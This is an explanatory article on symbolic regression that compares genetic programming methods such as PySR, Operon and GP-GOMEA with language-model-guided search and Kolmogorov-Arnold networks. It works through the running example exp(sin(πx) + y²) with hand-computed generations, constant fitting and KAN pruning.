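# Symbolic regression by genetic programming and by gradient-trained networks: recovery, cost and the auditing of formulas

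## What does it mean to recover a formula from data?

Symbolic regression fits data by searching for a formula, both its form and its constants. Scientists use it to look for laws in measurements. *Interpretable Scientific Discovery with Symbolic Regression* (Makke and Chawla, 2022) lists applications in astrophysics, chemistry, materials science, climatology and medicine. Its main attraction is that people can read the result. A short formula shows how the output depends on each input, so an auditor can check it. For most of its history the field has relied on genetic programming, which repeatedly combines and alters formulas and keeps the better ones. A newer method trains a Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN), a kind of neural network, and then converts it into a formula.

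Ordinary regression starts from a form that a person has chosen. Makke and Chawla illustrate this with the force F between two particles with charges q₁ and q₂, separated by a distance r. An analyst might assume that F = θ₀ + θ₁q₁ + θ₂q₂ + θ₃r. Fitting adjusts only the parameters, the four θs, to minimize the error, which is usually the sum of the squared differences between predictions and measurements. The fitted formula is easy to interpret, since a negative θ₃ means that the force falls as the distance grows, but no choice of θs turns it into the correct law, Coulomb's F = kq₁q₂/r².

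Symbolic regression searches for the form of a formula as well as its constants. The user supplies building blocks, such as +, ×, sin, exp, the input variables and constants, and the search covers the formulas that can be composed from them. *Call for Action* (Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of 25 symbolic regression methods, describes this as an added degree of freedom, because traditional models fix f(x, θ) in advance and look only for θ. The added freedom makes the space of formulas harder to search. A constant can be adjusted gradually, but the form changes in discrete steps, such as from a sine to a logarithm. The general problem is NP-hard, which means roughly that nobody knows a method that solves every case in reasonable time as the formulas grow.

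The library also limits what a search can find. Schmidt and Lipson (2009), in *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data*, filmed moving pendulums and searched the recorded motion for physical laws. When they removed both sine and cosine from the library, the search produced a polynomial in the pendulum's angle that matched the first terms of the series for the cosine. When they removed only the cosine, the search found sin(angle + π/2), which equals cos(angle).

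### Formulas as trees

A convenient running example is exp(sin(πx) + y²), which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *KAN*, use as a toy problem. Many symbolic regression programs store a formula as an expression tree, with operators at the inner nodes and variables or constants at the leaves. With y² written as y × y, the tree looks like this:

```
          exp
           |
           +
         /   \
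      sin     ×
       |     / \
       ×    y   y
      / \
     π   x
```

Evaluation runs from the leaves upward. For x = 0.5 and y = 1, the left branch gives sin(π/2) = 1, the right branch gives 1, their sum is 2, and the exponential at the top gives e² ≈ 7.39.

The tree has nine nodes: five operators and four leaves. The node count is the usual measure of a formula's complexity, but conventions differ. A program with a built-in squaring operator would need two nodes for the right branch instead of three, for a total of eight. *Deep symbolic regression* (2019), which describes a method that builds formulas by reinforcement learning, uses the default weights of an earlier program, Eureqa: 1 for +, −, ×, variables and constants, 2 for division, 3 for sine and cosine, and 4 for exponentials and logarithms. Under those weights the running example has a complexity of 14. Schmidt and Lipson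 counted terms, and Liu and colleagues, who compare networks, count parameters. Complexity figures from different studies are therefore rarely directly comparable.

### Error against complexity

Some limit on complexity is necessary because a large enough formula can fit any finite set of measurements, noise included. The common remedy is to add a penalty:

cost(f) = error(f) + β × complexity(f)

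*DeepPySR* (2026) writes the cost in this form and measures complexity by the number of nodes. The constant β sets how much each extra node must reduce the error to be worth adding. The method extends PySR, the open-source program that Cranmer (2023) introduced for scientific use.

Suppose someone has 100 measurements of the running example, with x and y spread evenly between −1 and 1 and random noise of typical size 0.1. Four invented candidate formulas might score about as follows.

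| Candidate | Nodes | Mean squared error | Cost at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| exp(sin(πx)) | 5 | 1.01 | 1.06 |
| x + exp(y × y) | 6 | 1.07 | 1.13 |
| exp(sin(πx) + y × y) | 9 | 0.0100 | 0.1000 |
| exp(sin(πx) + y × y) + 0.02x | 13 | 0.0099 | 0.1399 |

(Many studies report the square root of the mean squared error, the RMSE, which is in the same units as the output.) Nobody knows beforehand which β is right, and the choice affects which formula has the lowest cost. At β = 0.01 it is the true formula. At β = 0.3 the penalty on the true formula's nine nodes is so heavy that it is exp(sin(πx)), and at β = 0.00001 it is the formula with the spurious 0.02x, because that term has fitted a little of the noise.

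The Pareto front avoids the choice. It is the set of formulas for which no other candidate is both simpler and more accurate. In the table, x + exp(y × y) is off the front, since exp(sin(πx)) has fewer nodes and a smaller error. The other three are on it, and comparing them shows where extra nodes stop helping much. The error falls a hundredfold between five and nine nodes but barely changes between nine and thirteen. Schmidt and Lipson found a similar sharp drop in their own fronts, which they built with errors on data withheld from the search. In all their experiments, the formula at the drop was an exact physical law. That is encouraging, but they studied textbook systems with short laws, and the drop is harder to see when the noise is heavy or the true formula is long. Most of the methods that Aldeia and colleagues compared return a single formula instead of a front.

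### Prediction, extrapolation and recovery

A good score in such a table can serve different purposes. An engineer may only want accurate predictions inside the range of the sampled data, while a physicist may want predictions that hold outside it. Someone looking for a law wants recovery, meaning a formula mathematically equivalent to the one that generated the data, within the tolerance the study sets. People often treat success at one of these goals as evidence of success at the others, but it can be very weak evidence.

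Prediction inside the range of the data is the easiest to measure, because it only requires setting aside a random part of the data. But *ERBench* (Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues, 2026) shows that a formula can predict well inside the range and fail outside it. A polynomial fitted to the first 35 minutes of an object cooling by Newton's law was accurate over that period, but afterwards it predicted temperatures below that of the room, which the object cannot reach. A formula found by PySR predicted the later temperatures more accurately.

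The running example behaves the same way. Between −1 and 1, the cubic 2.69x − 2.90x³ follows sin(πx) with a typical error of about 0.07, so a formula with the cubic in place of the sine would do reasonably well on any test drawn from that range. At x = −2 and y = 0, however, that formula gives more than fifty million, while the true value is 1.

A method can also extrapolate well without recovering the formula. Kahlmeyer and colleagues point out that x² and x² + log x cannot be told apart from slightly noisy data at large x. At x = 1000, x² is a million and log x is only about 7. A method that returns x² would predict almost perfectly there but miss a term that might matter scientifically.

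The range of the data also affects which formula a search recovers. When Schmidt and Lipson used only data from a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another) swinging chaotically at high energy, their search settled on conservation of angular momentum, which is simpler than the exact law and nearly correct at speeds where gravity hardly matters. When they added data from slow swings, where that approximation fails, the same search converged on the exact energy law.

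Kahlmeyer and colleagues conclude that recovery of known formulas is the best test of a method meant for discovery. The argument seems right, though it depends on the known formulas resembling the unknown ones.

### Two ways to search

Attempts to automate the discovery of laws go back to the 1970s. Makke and Chawla describe BACON, which Patrick Langley developed late in that decade, as the first AI system built for scientific discovery. It applied hand-written heuristics to data and rediscovered versions of Coulomb's law and Galileo's pendulum law.

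Genetic programming replaced the heuristics with a kind of artificial evolution. John Koza, a computer scientist at Stanford, listed symbolic regression among its uses in a 1990 technical report. *Genetic programming as a means for programming computers by natural selection* (Koza, 1994) describes the procedure, which starts from hundreds or thousands of random trees, scores each one against the data, copies the fitter trees into the next generation, and makes new trees by swapping branches between fit parents. The user doesn't have to fix the size or shape of the formula beforehand. Schmidt and Lipson brought the approach to a wide scientific audience in 2009 through their pendulum paper and Eureqa, the program that grew out of their work. Many current methods, including PySR, are still variations on Koza's scheme.

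In the pendulum paper, Schmidt and Lipson wrote that their search had no prior knowledge of physics. Hillar and Sommer (2012), in *Comment on the Article "Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data"*, proved that the published scoring rule for systems with more than two variables gives every function the same score, so it could not have guided a search. They argued that Schmidt and Lipson must have used a different rule, and that the likely candidates already contain Hamilton's equations or Newton's second law. The journal *Science* rejected their comment, but the proof can be checked in a few lines of algebra. Their conclusion about the rule actually used is an inference, but the exchange shows that a person's knowledge can enter through the scoring rule as well as through the library.

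The newer route comes from neural networks, whose standard type is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP. An MLP passes numbers through layers of nodes. Each node in a middle layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds them up together with an adjustable constant, and sends the total through a fixed bent curve, for example z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). An MLP with two inputs, five middle nodes and one output computes

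f(x, y) = c + v₁σ(w₁x + u₁y + b₁) + … + v₅σ(w₅x + u₅y + b₅)

where σ is the fixed curve. Each middle node has four parameters of its own, and c brings the total to 21. With enough middle nodes, such a network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range as closely as one likes. It is a formula in the literal sense, but nobody could look at its 21 fitted numbers and see a sine or a square in them.

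Gradient descent is the usual way to set the parameters. A computer works out how the error would change if each parameter rose slightly, moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats. Take a model with one parameter, θx, and one measurement, an output of 6 at x = 2. Starting from θ = 1, the squared error is (6 − 2)² = 16 and its slope with respect to θ is −16. Moving θ downhill by 0.05 times the slope takes it to 1.8 and cuts the error to 5.76. Further steps bring θ towards 3. The same arithmetic works for millions of parameters at once. Gradient descent needs an error that changes smoothly, so it can tune the constants in an expression tree but cannot exchange one operator for another.

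A KAN avoids this by making the curves adjustable. Each connection carries a learned function of one variable, called its edge function, and the nodes only add. The running example needs three connections: one from x that learns sin(πx), one from y that learns y², and one from their sum to the output that learns the exponential. Liu and colleagues write this shape as [2, 1, 1], for two inputs, one middle node and one output. Gradient-based training adjusts the curves to fit the data. A later step, symbolification, replaces each curve with a named function, shifted and scaled to fit.

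Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (KANs) rest on a theorem by Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold, which shows that any continuous function of several variables on a bounded range can be built from one-variable functions and addition. The one-variable functions may be jagged, even fractal, so machine learning researchers had largely dismissed the theorem. Liu and colleagues allowed networks of any width and depth, and expected most functions in science to have smoother representations. In their demonstration, they started with five middle nodes, cut the network down to one, and obtained 1.0·exp(1.0y² + 1.0 sin(3.14x)), the correct formula up to rounding. This example suits a KAN unusually well because three curves and one addition express it exactly. Even the product x × y needs a second middle node, because a KAN has no multiplication and must build products from sums and squares.

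## How does genetic programming search for a formula?

Genetic programming builds new formulas from the better ones in a population. The steps are easiest to follow in a small program such as TinyGP, a short version of Koza's procedure. *The Inefficiency of Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression* (Kronberger, de Franca and colleagues, 2024) adapted TinyGP. With the paper's settings for short formulas, the adapted program works as follows.

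1. **Random trees.** The program builds 100 trees from the library. Half of them fill every branch to a chosen depth. The other half may stop early at a variable or constant, which gives the population a variety of shapes.
2. **Scoring.** It evaluates each tree on the data and records the error.
3. **Selection.** To choose a parent, it draws two trees at random and takes the one with the smaller error. Such a tournament favors good trees but leaves mediocre ones a chance. Larger tournaments favor the best trees more strongly.
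4. **Crossover.** It picks a random node in one parent and replaces the branch there with a random branch from a second parent.
5. **Mutation.** It walks through the new tree and, at each node, has a 25% chance of stopping to replace the branch there with a small random one.
6. **Replacement.** The 100 new trees replace the old ones, except that the best formula so far takes the place of the worst new tree. This exception is known as elitism.
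7. **Stopping.** The program stops after 250 generations, or at most 25,000 formulas. Other programs stop at a time limit or once the error is small enough.

### One generation by hand

The search starts with four noise-free measurements of the running example, exp(sin(πx) + y²), a library of +, ×, sin, exp, x, y and π, and a population of four random trees. The middle columns of the table give each formula's output at the four points (x, y).

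| Formula | Origin | Nodes | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0) | (−0.5, 0) | (0.5, 1) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *measured value* | | | 1.00 | 2.72 | 0.37 | 7.39 | |
| exp(x) | random | 2 | 1.00 | 1.65 | 0.61 | 1.65 | 8.54 |
| x + y × y | random | 5 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 1.50 | 10.34 |
| x × y | random | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 14.00 |
| sin(x) × y | random | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.48 | 14.07 |
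| exp(x + y × y) | crossover | 6 | 1.00 | 1.65 | 0.61 | 4.48 | 2.41 |
| x | crossover | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 13.53 |
| sin(π × x) + y × y | mutation | 8 | 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 | 8.72 |
| sin(x) | mutation | 2 | 0 | 0.48 | −0.48 | 0.48 | 13.62 |

All four random trees fit worse than a formula that always returns the average measurement, 2.87, which has an error of 7.55. This is normal at the start of a search. When Kronberger and colleagues listed every distinct short formula for a dataset on water flow in rough pipes, only about 10% fitted better than a constant.

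Suppose the first tournament draws exp(x) and x × y, and the second draws x + y × y and sin(x) × y. The winners are exp(x) and x + y × y. In Koza's form of crossover, the parents swap branches to produce two children. If the first parent is cut at its x and the second at its root, x + y × y replaces the x inside the exponential. The resulting child, exp(x + y × y), has less than a third of the better parent's error. The other child is just x, which is nearly useless.

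Mutation produces the other two children. In one, a random branch sin(π × x) replaces the x in x + y × y. In the other, exp(x) becomes sin(x), which ruins the fit. Elitism then replaces sin(x) with the old exp(x).

In the next generation, a crossover could replace the x in exp(x + y × y) with the branch sin(π × x) and produce the exact formula. A real search usually makes thousands of useless edits for each good one, but the example shows how crossover is meant to combine parts of the answer from two trees.

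### Why formulas grow

Trujillo (2026), in *Minimalist Genetic Programming*, defines bloat as an increase in a model's size that doesn't improve its performance, and describes it as apparently built into any evolution guided by a fitness score. One reason is that there are far more long ways than short ways to write the same function. For example, exp(x + y × y) also equals exp(x + y × y + x − x), exp(x + y × y + y − y) and so on. When an edit leaves the error unchanged, the new tree is therefore more likely to be a long version than a short one. Branches that don't affect the output may also protect a tree, because a cut in x − x can do less damage than one in y × y.

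The simplest remedy is a size limit. Kronberger and colleagues give any tree over the limit a very poor score, so selection removes it. A second remedy is the penalty β × complexity from the previous section, which requires someone to choose β. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) replaces the fixed penalty with one that adjusts during the search. PySR multiplies a formula's error by a factor that grows with the number of recent formulas of the same size. If the population fills up with 15-node formulas, their scores get worse, and the search spreads out again over shorter and longer ones.

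Multi-objective selection treats error and size as separate goals. A common version, NSGA-II, pools the old and new formulas and finds their Pareto front, then the front of those that remain, and so on. It fills the next population in that order. In the table, the first front contains x, exp(x) and exp(x + y × y). If the population has room for four formulas, three others are candidates for the last place: sin(x), x + y × y and sin(π × x) + y × y. The last of these is long and inaccurate, but it contains the one branch that the next generation needs. Because poor formulas can contain useful branches, programs keep hundreds or thousands of formulas, and strong pressure towards short ones can be harmful early in a search.

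### Finding the constants

Koza's original method drew constants at random when it built the trees and relied on evolution to select and combine them. Aldeia and colleagues point out that poor constants can misdirect the search. If a law contains the number 2.69, the method cannot recover the law until it draws that number or assembles it from others. Meanwhile, the correct form scores badly and may disappear from the population.

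Linear scaling was the first large improvement. *Shape-constrained Symbolic Regression* (2021) credits it to Keijzer, who described it in 2003. Before scoring a formula f, the program replaces it with a + b·f and computes the best a and b exactly:

b = Σ(f − f̄)(t − t̄) / Σ(f − f̄)²  and  a = t̄ − b·f̄

Here t stands for the measured values, and the bars mark averages. Scaling reverses the ranking of the two parents in the worked example. Without scaling, exp(x) has an error of 8.54 and x + y × y has an error of 10.34. With the best a and b for each, the error of exp(x) is 2.95, while that of 1.50 + 3.64(x + y × y) is 0.32. Any formula with two fitted constants looks better than it should on only four measurements, but the reversal has a general cause, which is that the raw error penalizes a formula with the right shape for being in the wrong units.

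Linear scaling cannot reach a constant inside a sine or an exponential. For those, many programs use nonlinear least squares, usually the Levenberg-Marquardt algorithm. It starts from the tree's present constants and repeatedly changes them by

step = (JᵀJ + λI)⁻¹ Jᵀr

where r lists the differences between measurements and predictions, and J records how much each prediction changes when each constant rises slightly. The damping number λ controls the size and direction of the step. As *Benchmarking symbolic regression constant optimization schemes* (2024) explains, λ starts large, which gives cautious downhill steps like those of gradient descent. Once the fit improves, λ shrinks, and the algorithm takes longer steps that use the curvature of the error.

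Fitting the constants in every tree to convergence would take a lot of computation, so programs stop early. *Predicting Friction System Performance with Symbolic Regression and Genetic Programming* (2021) describes a program that runs only ten fitting iterations on each formula. If the error falls, the program writes the improved constants back into the tree. Children inherit these constants, so the fitting can continue over many generations.

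Fitting each candidate formula's constants before scoring it brings the score much closer to measuring the form alone, so genetic programming can find laws with arbitrary measured constants. Without fitting, the search must find the right form and the right numbers at the same time. Fitting also allows a search across several datasets at once. *Multi-View Symbolic Regression* (2024) fits separate constants to each dataset and scores the form by its worst fit, so a formula scores well only if it suits all of them.

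Fitting the constants can still fail. Suppose the true relation is sin(πx), with x spread evenly between −1 and 1, and a tree has the correct form, sin(θx). If θ starts at 9, small downhill steps take it to about 10.4 and stop, because the error is higher on both sides. The mean squared error there is 0.92. A formula that always returns zero has an error of 0.50, so selection would favour it over the correct form.

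Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Good Equations Get Bad Scores*, measured how often such failures matter. They studied the search records of LLM-SR, a system in which a language model proposes the formulas, on 129 problems. On average, 22% of the discarded formulas would have beaten the one the search kept if the program had fitted their constants properly. In the worst search, the share was 66%.

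SAGE-Fit separates the constants that can be calculated directly from those that need a search. In a·sin(bx + c), the best a can be calculated exactly for any given b and c, so only b and c need a search. SAGE-Fit starts that search from several points whose predictions differ as much as possible. On 200 promising formulas from real searches, a standard fitting routine with one starting point did much worse than the best available fit 70% of the time. Restarting the same routine from several points cut this to 54.5%, and SAGE-Fit cut it to 9.5%. SAGE-Fit took about 0.6 seconds per formula, against 0.2 for the single start, but with the same half hour per problem, PySR with SAGE-Fit still recovered more formulas than ordinary PySR in all four scientific fields tested, for instance 29% against 13% in biology.

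### PySR, Operon and GP-GOMEA

PySR runs many populations of formulas side by side. The defaults in Cranmer's paper are 40 populations of 1,000 formulas each. The formulas start as tiny random expressions such as 3.2 + x, and each population then repeats three stages: evolve, simplify and optimize.

In the first stage, PySR makes 300,000 edits to the population. For each, it draws 12 formulas at random, usually picks the fittest, and edits a copy of it. The edit may change a constant or an operator, insert or delete part of the tree, or start again with a new tree. Crossover happens only 1% of the time, whereas the program of Kronberger and colleagues uses it for every child. An edit that raises the error can still survive, with a probability that falls during the round, so the search explores more widely at first. This is called simulated annealing. The edited copy replaces the oldest formula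 in the population, not the worst, so a good formula can last only through its descendants. Cranmer included this rule because earlier work had found that it prevents a population from converging too soon on one form.

In the second and third stages, PySR simplifies every formula algebraically and fits its constants with a few steps of BFGS, a gradient-based optimizer. Cranmer deliberately delays simplification to preserve structure that later edits can use. For example, x × x − x × x equals zero, but simplifying it immediately would discard an expression that is one edit away from x × x − x × y.

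During migration, which follows each round, each formula has a 5% chance of being replaced by one of the best formulas from the other populations, and a further 5% chance of being replaced by one from a permanent list of the most accurate formulas at each size. The user receives this list at the end.

Operon, a C++ program, puts more weight on speed and on fitting. According to *Symbolic Regression in Materials Science* (2022), it stores each tree as a flat sequence in which operators follow their arguments, and it creates each new formula in its own thread. The running example becomes

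π x × sin y y × + exp

Every branch is an unbroken stretch of this sequence, so crossover only has to copy a slice. The branch sin(π × x), for example, is the first four symbols. *New Closed-Form Approximations in Statistical Mechanics Obtained by Symbolic Regression* (2026) lists three mutations besides crossover: a new random branch, a changed symbol, and a "hoist", which shortens the tree by replacing a branch with a smaller one from inside it.

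Operon fits constants with Levenberg-Marquardt as part of the search, and it can use NSGA-II to trade error against size. Aldeia and colleagues note that Operon attaches a weight to each leaf. The weights help accuracy but make formulas harder to read. For example, y × y becomes (c₂y) × (c₃y), in which only the product c₂c₃ matters, so one constant is redundant.

GP-GOMEA changes crossover, which ordinarily cuts trees at random and often breaks up combinations that work, as it did when it left the bare x in the worked example. GP-GOMEA uses linkage learning to find positions in the trees whose symbols tend to occur together across the population. It copies the symbols at those positions as a group from one formula to another and keeps the change only if the fit does not get worse. It works within a small tree of fixed shape, which keeps its formulas short. Accounts differ on how it handles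 constants. Aldeia and colleagues list it among the programs that optimize them, but its earlier versions relied on random ones.

Even good programs evaluate many equivalent formulas. Kronberger and colleagues tested this on the pipe-flow data and on a dataset about the motion of galaxies, with formulas so short that they could list every distinct one and find the best. Their small program missed the best formula in all 50 runs at each size limit. For pipe flow with at most 12 nodes, the best possible mean squared error was 0.00146. The small program's best run reached 0.00201, and Operon's reached 0.00168. Only 10 to 20% of the formulas the small program evaluated were distinct once simplified, and Operon's figures were similar. In a typical generation of the pipe-flow search at these limits, about half of the formulas simplified to a constant.

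A random search through the list of distinct formulas needed roughly a tenth as many formulas as genetic programming to succeed as often. This comparison favors random search because it leaves out the computation needed to make the list and fit the constants thoroughly. Genetic programming needed fewer evaluations of formulas on the data. It is also unclear how much of its repetition is wasted, because a redundant formula can be a useful intermediate step, as in Cranmer's example. These limits are also far tighter than usual. With up to 20 nodes allowed, both programs found longer formulas that were more accurate than the best 12-node one.

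### Guided edits and formulas from language models

Random edits are mostly useless, so several groups have trained models to propose better ones. *GESR* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses two BERT models, which are language models that learn by filling in blanks. To mutate a formula, GESR writes its tree as a sequence of symbols and hides one or more of them. The first model predicts the hidden symbols from the data and the rest of the formula. For crossover, the second model predicts where to cut two parent formulas, based on the formulas and the data. The rest of the loop is ordinary genetic programming, with BFGS to fit the constants.

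To create training examples for mutation, the training program generates a random target formula and a second random formula, then looks for replacement symbols that bring the second closer to the target. The model learns to make the edit if it improves the fit, and to make the reverse edit if it worsens the fit.

Li and colleagues tested GESR with and without the two models on 13 groups of benchmark problems, scoring fit by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average. The guided version averaged about 0.99, against 0.95 for the unguided one. On average, its formulas had 19 nodes against 39, and it took about 30% less time. (The paper's summary gives 22 nodes and 33% less time, which doesn't quite match the rows of its results table.) The guided version also fitted slightly better than PySR on average, 0.990 against 0.988, with shorter formulas.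 None of these figures measures recovery. On the one group of data with no known formula, the unguided version fitted better, 0.952 against 0.936, but its formulas were much longer. GESR also doesn't work on problems with more input variables than its training examples had.

A trained model's training data may include the test formulas, a risk that doesn't arise with random edits. Li and colleagues removed any training formula whose sequence of symbols matched that of a test formula. This helps, but it misses equivalent formulas written differently, such as x + y when the test formula is y + x.

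The risk is greater for general language models, whose training data include physics textbooks. LLM-SR prompts a language model with a description of the scientific problem, and the model proposes whole formulas as short Python programs with the constants left unset. An optimizer fits the constants, and an evolutionary search across several populations keeps the better programs. Because the model has learned some science in training, its proposals can be far more sensible than random trees.

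Wang and colleagues tested LLM-SR on problems that are hard to solve from memory because each combines familiar scientific terms with invented ones. LLM-SR recovered 4% to 17% of the formulas, depending on the field, and 8% to 21% with SAGE-Fit. The test used Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model from 2024, so the results are little evidence of what the strongest models of 2026 could do.

AutoSR (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) departs further from genetic programming by searching over investigations instead of formulas. One language-model agent proposes a formula, writes and runs code to test it, and records its reasoning. A second agent reruns the key calculations and scores the work. AutoSR then decides which line of investigation to extend and passes on the full record, including the failed attempts. It also runs conventional programs such as PySR on the same problem.

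AutoSR recovered the correct formula on all nine of its test problems. Three came from a benchmark in cosmology and astroparticle physics, and none of 12 published methods had recovered them. The other six came from a set of 111 known scientific equations, rearranged to solve for an unusual variable. The best published recovery rate on that set was 31.5%. Each successful proposal took 6 to 33 minutes, not counting reviews and abandoned lines of work. Zhang and colleagues chose the nine problems for their difficulty and report one successful search for each, so there is no recovery rate to compare with the 31.5%.

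The results also don't show how much of the work was discovery. The agents had no access to the internet or the answers, but they were given a description of each problem and its variables. A model that has memorized an equation and can match it to the variables needs only to rearrange it, which is much easier than finding it from data. Zhang and colleagues note that AutoSR's formulas were written differently from the benchmark's versions, which is consistent with real reconstruction, but they acknowledge that they cannot rule out memorization. Recall does no harm if the goal is only to get the right formula, because the formula must still fit the data, but it could make the score far too high as an estimate of how the system would do on an unknown law. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose tests on newly constructed problems and on private data.

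## How does a gradient-trained network turn into a formula?

Genetic programming works on written formulas from the first generation, whereas a KAN has a formula only after training, once a person or a program has matched each of its learned curves to a known function.

### The theorem behind the name

In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert asked whether one can build every continuous function of three variables out of functions of two. He guessed not, and in 1957 Kolmogorov and Arnold proved him wrong. Kolmogorov's final version covers any number of variables, each between 0 and 1, and uses only addition and functions of one variable:

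f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ Φ_q( φ_{q,1}(x₁) + … + φ_{q,n}(xₙ) ),  with q running from 0 to 2n

The Kolmogorov–Arnold representation of a function f of two variables uses ten inner curves φ and five outer curves Φ. Noorizadegan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, stress that the ten inner curves are the same for every f. Only the five outer curves depend on f.

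The inner curves are rough because of this universality. If they were smooth, each inner sum would be constant along smooth contour lines in the square, and its outer curve would have to give every point on a line the same value. Five functions with that restriction cannot add up to every continuous f. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Hou, Ji and colleagues, 2024) describes the inner curves as typically nowhere differentiable, with no definite slope at any point. That is too strong, since the standard constructions use increasing curves, which have a slope almost everywhere, but the curves do have kinks at every scale. A spline with a manageable number of pieces cannot follow such a curve, and a finite dataset gives no information about the detail between its points.

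Liu and colleagues let the inner curves adapt to the data, which removes the reason for the roughness, and allow more layers. In their example, three layers of smooth curves express exp(sin(x₁² + x₂²) + sin(x₃² + x₄²)) exactly, but two may not be enough.

Kolmogorov's proof no longer applies once the curves are smooth and the width is free, as Hou and colleagues point out, so the theorem's guarantee is lost. Noorizadegan and colleagues call the design inspired by the theorem rather than dictated by it. The theorem is therefore little reason to expect a KAN to find a law. Success depends on whether the law has a short representation in smooth curves, as many textbook formulas do.

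### Layers of adjustable curves

A KAN layer with n inputs computes each of its outputs as a sum of curves:

output_j = φ_{j,1}(x₁) + φ_{j,2}(x₂) + … + φ_{j,n}(xₙ)

Each layer has one edge function φ for every pair of input and output, and a deeper network feeds the outputs of one layer into the next. The running example, exp(sin(πx) + y²), starts from a [2, 5, 1] network, which has ten edge functions in its first layer and five in its second. This is the shape the theorem gives for two variables.

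Liu and colleagues write each edge function as

φ(x) = w_b·b(x) + w_s·spline(x),  where b(x) = x/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and spline(x) = Σ cᵢBᵢ(x)

Each Bᵢ is a fixed, smooth bump that is zero except over a few neighboring grid intervals, so raising cᵢ lifts the curve only there. With cubic pieces and G intervals there are G + 3 bumps, so a curve on a three-interval grid has six coefficients plus the two weights. The [2, 5, 1] network has 120 adjustable numbers, compared with 21 for the MLP of the same shape. Other families of functions, such as Gaussian bumps or sines and cosines, can replace the splines.

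Each edge function starts close to a scaled copy of b(x), because the cᵢ are small random numbers at first. The spline changes that shape as training goes on. Training also shifts the values that arrive at the later edges, sometimes beyond the range of their grids, so the program repeatedly moves each grid to cover its current inputs.

Every step of this calculation is differentiable, so ordinary gradient methods can train the whole network at once. Liu and colleagues mostly use L-BFGS, a variant of the BFGS optimizer that PySR uses to fit its constants.

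A coarse grid limits the accuracy. An MLP's user who wants more accuracy usually trains a larger network from scratch, but a KAN's user can refine the grid of a trained network. This is grid extension. For each edge, the program lays down a finer grid with new bumps B′ⱼ and chooses their coefficients to reproduce the old curve as closely as possible:

minimize over c′:  the average over x of ( Σ c′ⱼB′ⱼ(x) − Σ cᵢBᵢ(x) )²

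This is a least-squares problem with a direct solution. Training then continues from the same curves with more freedom to adjust them.

Liu and colleagues trained the [2, 5, 1] network on 1,000 samples of the running example and refined the grid every 200 steps, from 3 points up to 1,000. The training error dropped sharply after each refinement except the last. The error on fresh data fell until the grid had about 50 intervals, then rose because the finer curves had begun to overfit the sample. Liu and colleagues suggest that this error starts to rise when the network has about as many parameters as there are data points, which for 15 curves means about 67 intervals. With a [2, 1, 1] network, which has only three curves, the error fell further and started to rise at a finer grid. The smaller network therefore predicts better and is easier to read, but a user who doesn't know the formula won't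 know that one middle node is enough.

### Removing the curves that do nothing

The usual way to find a small network is to train a large one under a penalty that pushes unneeded curves towards zero. Liu and colleagues define the size of an edge function, its L1 norm, as the average of |φ(x)| over the data. They train the network to minimize

prediction error + λ·Σ over layers ( μ₁·L + μ₂·S )

where L is the sum of the sizes in a layer, and S is the entropy of the layer:

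S = −Σ p log p,  where p is one edge's share of L

The running example shows why the L1 term is not enough. One middle node can compute u = sin(πx) + y², and the output edge can apply exp(u). But five identical nodes can instead each compute u/5, and five output edges can each apply exp(5v)/5 to their input v = u/5. This network has fifteen curves instead of three, but its predictions are the same, and so is L in both layers, because five curves at a fifth of the size add up to the same total. The entropy does change. It is low when a few edges hold most of the total, and it rises by log 5 ≈ 1.6 in each layer when the total is spread over five copies. Liu and colleagues got many duplicate curves when they left the entropy term out.

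After training, a pruning step removes idle nodes. Each middle node gets an incoming score, the size of the largest curve feeding it, and an outgoing score, the size of the largest curve leaving it. The step keeps a node only if both scores exceed a threshold, normally 0.01.

These scores are local, so they can mislead when a node sends a large signal to another node whose own output doesn't affect the result. *KAN 2.0* (2024), a follow-up, replaces the local sizes with attribution scores, which are computed backwards from the output node, whose score is 1. An edge's score is the score of the node it feeds, multiplied by how much the edge's signal varies relative to that node's total. A node's score is the sum of the scores of the edges that leave it. On (x₁² + x₂²)² + (x₃² + x₄²)², where all four variables matter equally, the attribution scores came out equal, while the L1 sizes made x₃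 and x₄ look more important. The attribution scores can also identify irrelevant inputs to remove before anyone tries to read the network.

A network can also be pruned during training instead of afterwards. *Optimized Architectures for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) attaches adjustable gates to the network and trains them together with the curves to learn which parts to switch off.

### Five steps to a formula

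Liu and colleagues describe the whole procedure through an imaginary user, Alice, who has data from the running example but doesn't know the formula.

1. She trains a [2, 5, 1] network with the penalties. Four of the five middle nodes fade.
2. She prunes the network, which leaves a [2, 1, 1] network with three curves. The curve from x looks like a sine wave, the curve from y like a parabola, and the last one like an exponential.
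3. She replaces each curve with the named function she recognizes. If she recognizes none, the program suggests candidates.
4. She trains the network again. Only the shifts and scales of the named functions can still change, four for each curve and twelve in all. The error falls to the limit of the computer's arithmetic.
5. A computer algebra program writes out the result, 1.0·exp(1.0y² + 1.0 sin(3.14x)).

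The third step is symbolification. A learned curve is rarely a plain sine or square, because the network is free to shift and stretch the numbers that pass through it. The program therefore records the inputs x and outputs y of one edge over the data and, for each candidate f in its library, looks for the constants that give

y ≈ c·f(ax + b) + d

For any fixed a and b, linear regression gives the best c and d directly. The program tries a grid of values for a and b, then repeats the search with finer grids around the best pair. SAGE-Fit divides the work similarly, but this problem is much easier because each fit involves one variable and one function.

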